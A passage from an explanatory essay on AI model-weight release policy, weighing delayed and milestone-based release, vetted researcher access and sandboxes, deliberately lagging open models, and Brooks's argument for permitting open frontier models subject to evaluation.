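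The developer normally chooses the release date and the first recipients, so it can use a delay to grant early access as a favour. It can also change its mind and never publish the weights. Commey recommends tying the release to milestones such as tested fixes and protected systems. An outside body could verify these milestones, which would make it harder for the developer to extend the delay for commercial reasons.

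Özcan and colleagues propose letting only approved researchers download models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value. They compare this to the UK Biobank, which gives vetted scientists access to medical data. Such a system could support independent research and let several institutions keep a check on the developer.

Weights shared only with approved organisations can still leak. Meta gave the first Llama model to approved researchers in 2023, and it was public within about a week. If 500 organisations hold a copy and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 39%. Özcan and colleagues also suggest sandboxes, in which researchers work with a model but never receive the weights. This prevents researchers from leaking the weights, but whoever runs the sandbox can watch the researchers and cut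 off their access.

Vetting therefore creates a small group with privileged access, and someone has to choose its members. Several independent bodies could each approve users, so a critic refused by one could apply to another, but the most lenient body would then set the standard. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any level of open release, which would leave most of the world without them.

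A developer can openly release only smaller models that are useful but well behind its best. According to Brooks, OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was behind the frontier, and it released the stronger, closed GPT-5 two days later. The smaller gpt-oss model needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, which lets far more people run it than can run Kimi K3. Models like this keep routine work cheap and let people work in private. But they do little to limit the power of a company with a much stronger private model, and the developer alone decides how far behind they should be.

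### The case for openness at the frontier

Brooks objects to making that gap permanent. Brooks, who used to lead public policy at Stability AI, a publisher of open image models, argues that governments should allow powerful open models by default and restrict one only when there is strong evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. Model developers aren't the only ones who can prevent harm. Banks can block fraudulent payments, and laboratories that make DNA to order can screen their customers. Brooks also thinks uncertain liability for misuse hurts open developers most, because they can't control what others do with their models.

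This case is weakest on what to do when evidence is poor. Low confidence in a danger is a good reason not to impose a permanent ban, but it is also when people can learn the most from testing. If the harm is both irreversible and very large, evidence good enough to satisfy Brooks might come only after the release. Brooks's August 2025 claim that the best models gave criminals only negligible advantages is also hard to defend for hacking, now that GLM-5.3 has produced working attacks on six versions of Firefox.

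Brooks's argument is stronger against general-purpose restrictions that outlast the uncertainty that prompted them. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, whose author also supports open weights, similarly asks whether restrictions would improve safety or mainly concentrate power in the largest laboratories. A short test with published criteria is much less likely to concentrate power in this way than a standing rule that open models must stay a year behind.

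Brooks would accept, if necessary, a requirement for outside evaluation before release. Developers would share the findings with government institutes and document their decision. This is close to what Amodei wants, except that the developer would still decide whether to release the model. No official could hold back a model for political reasons, but a developer short of customers could release one despite a bad evaluation.
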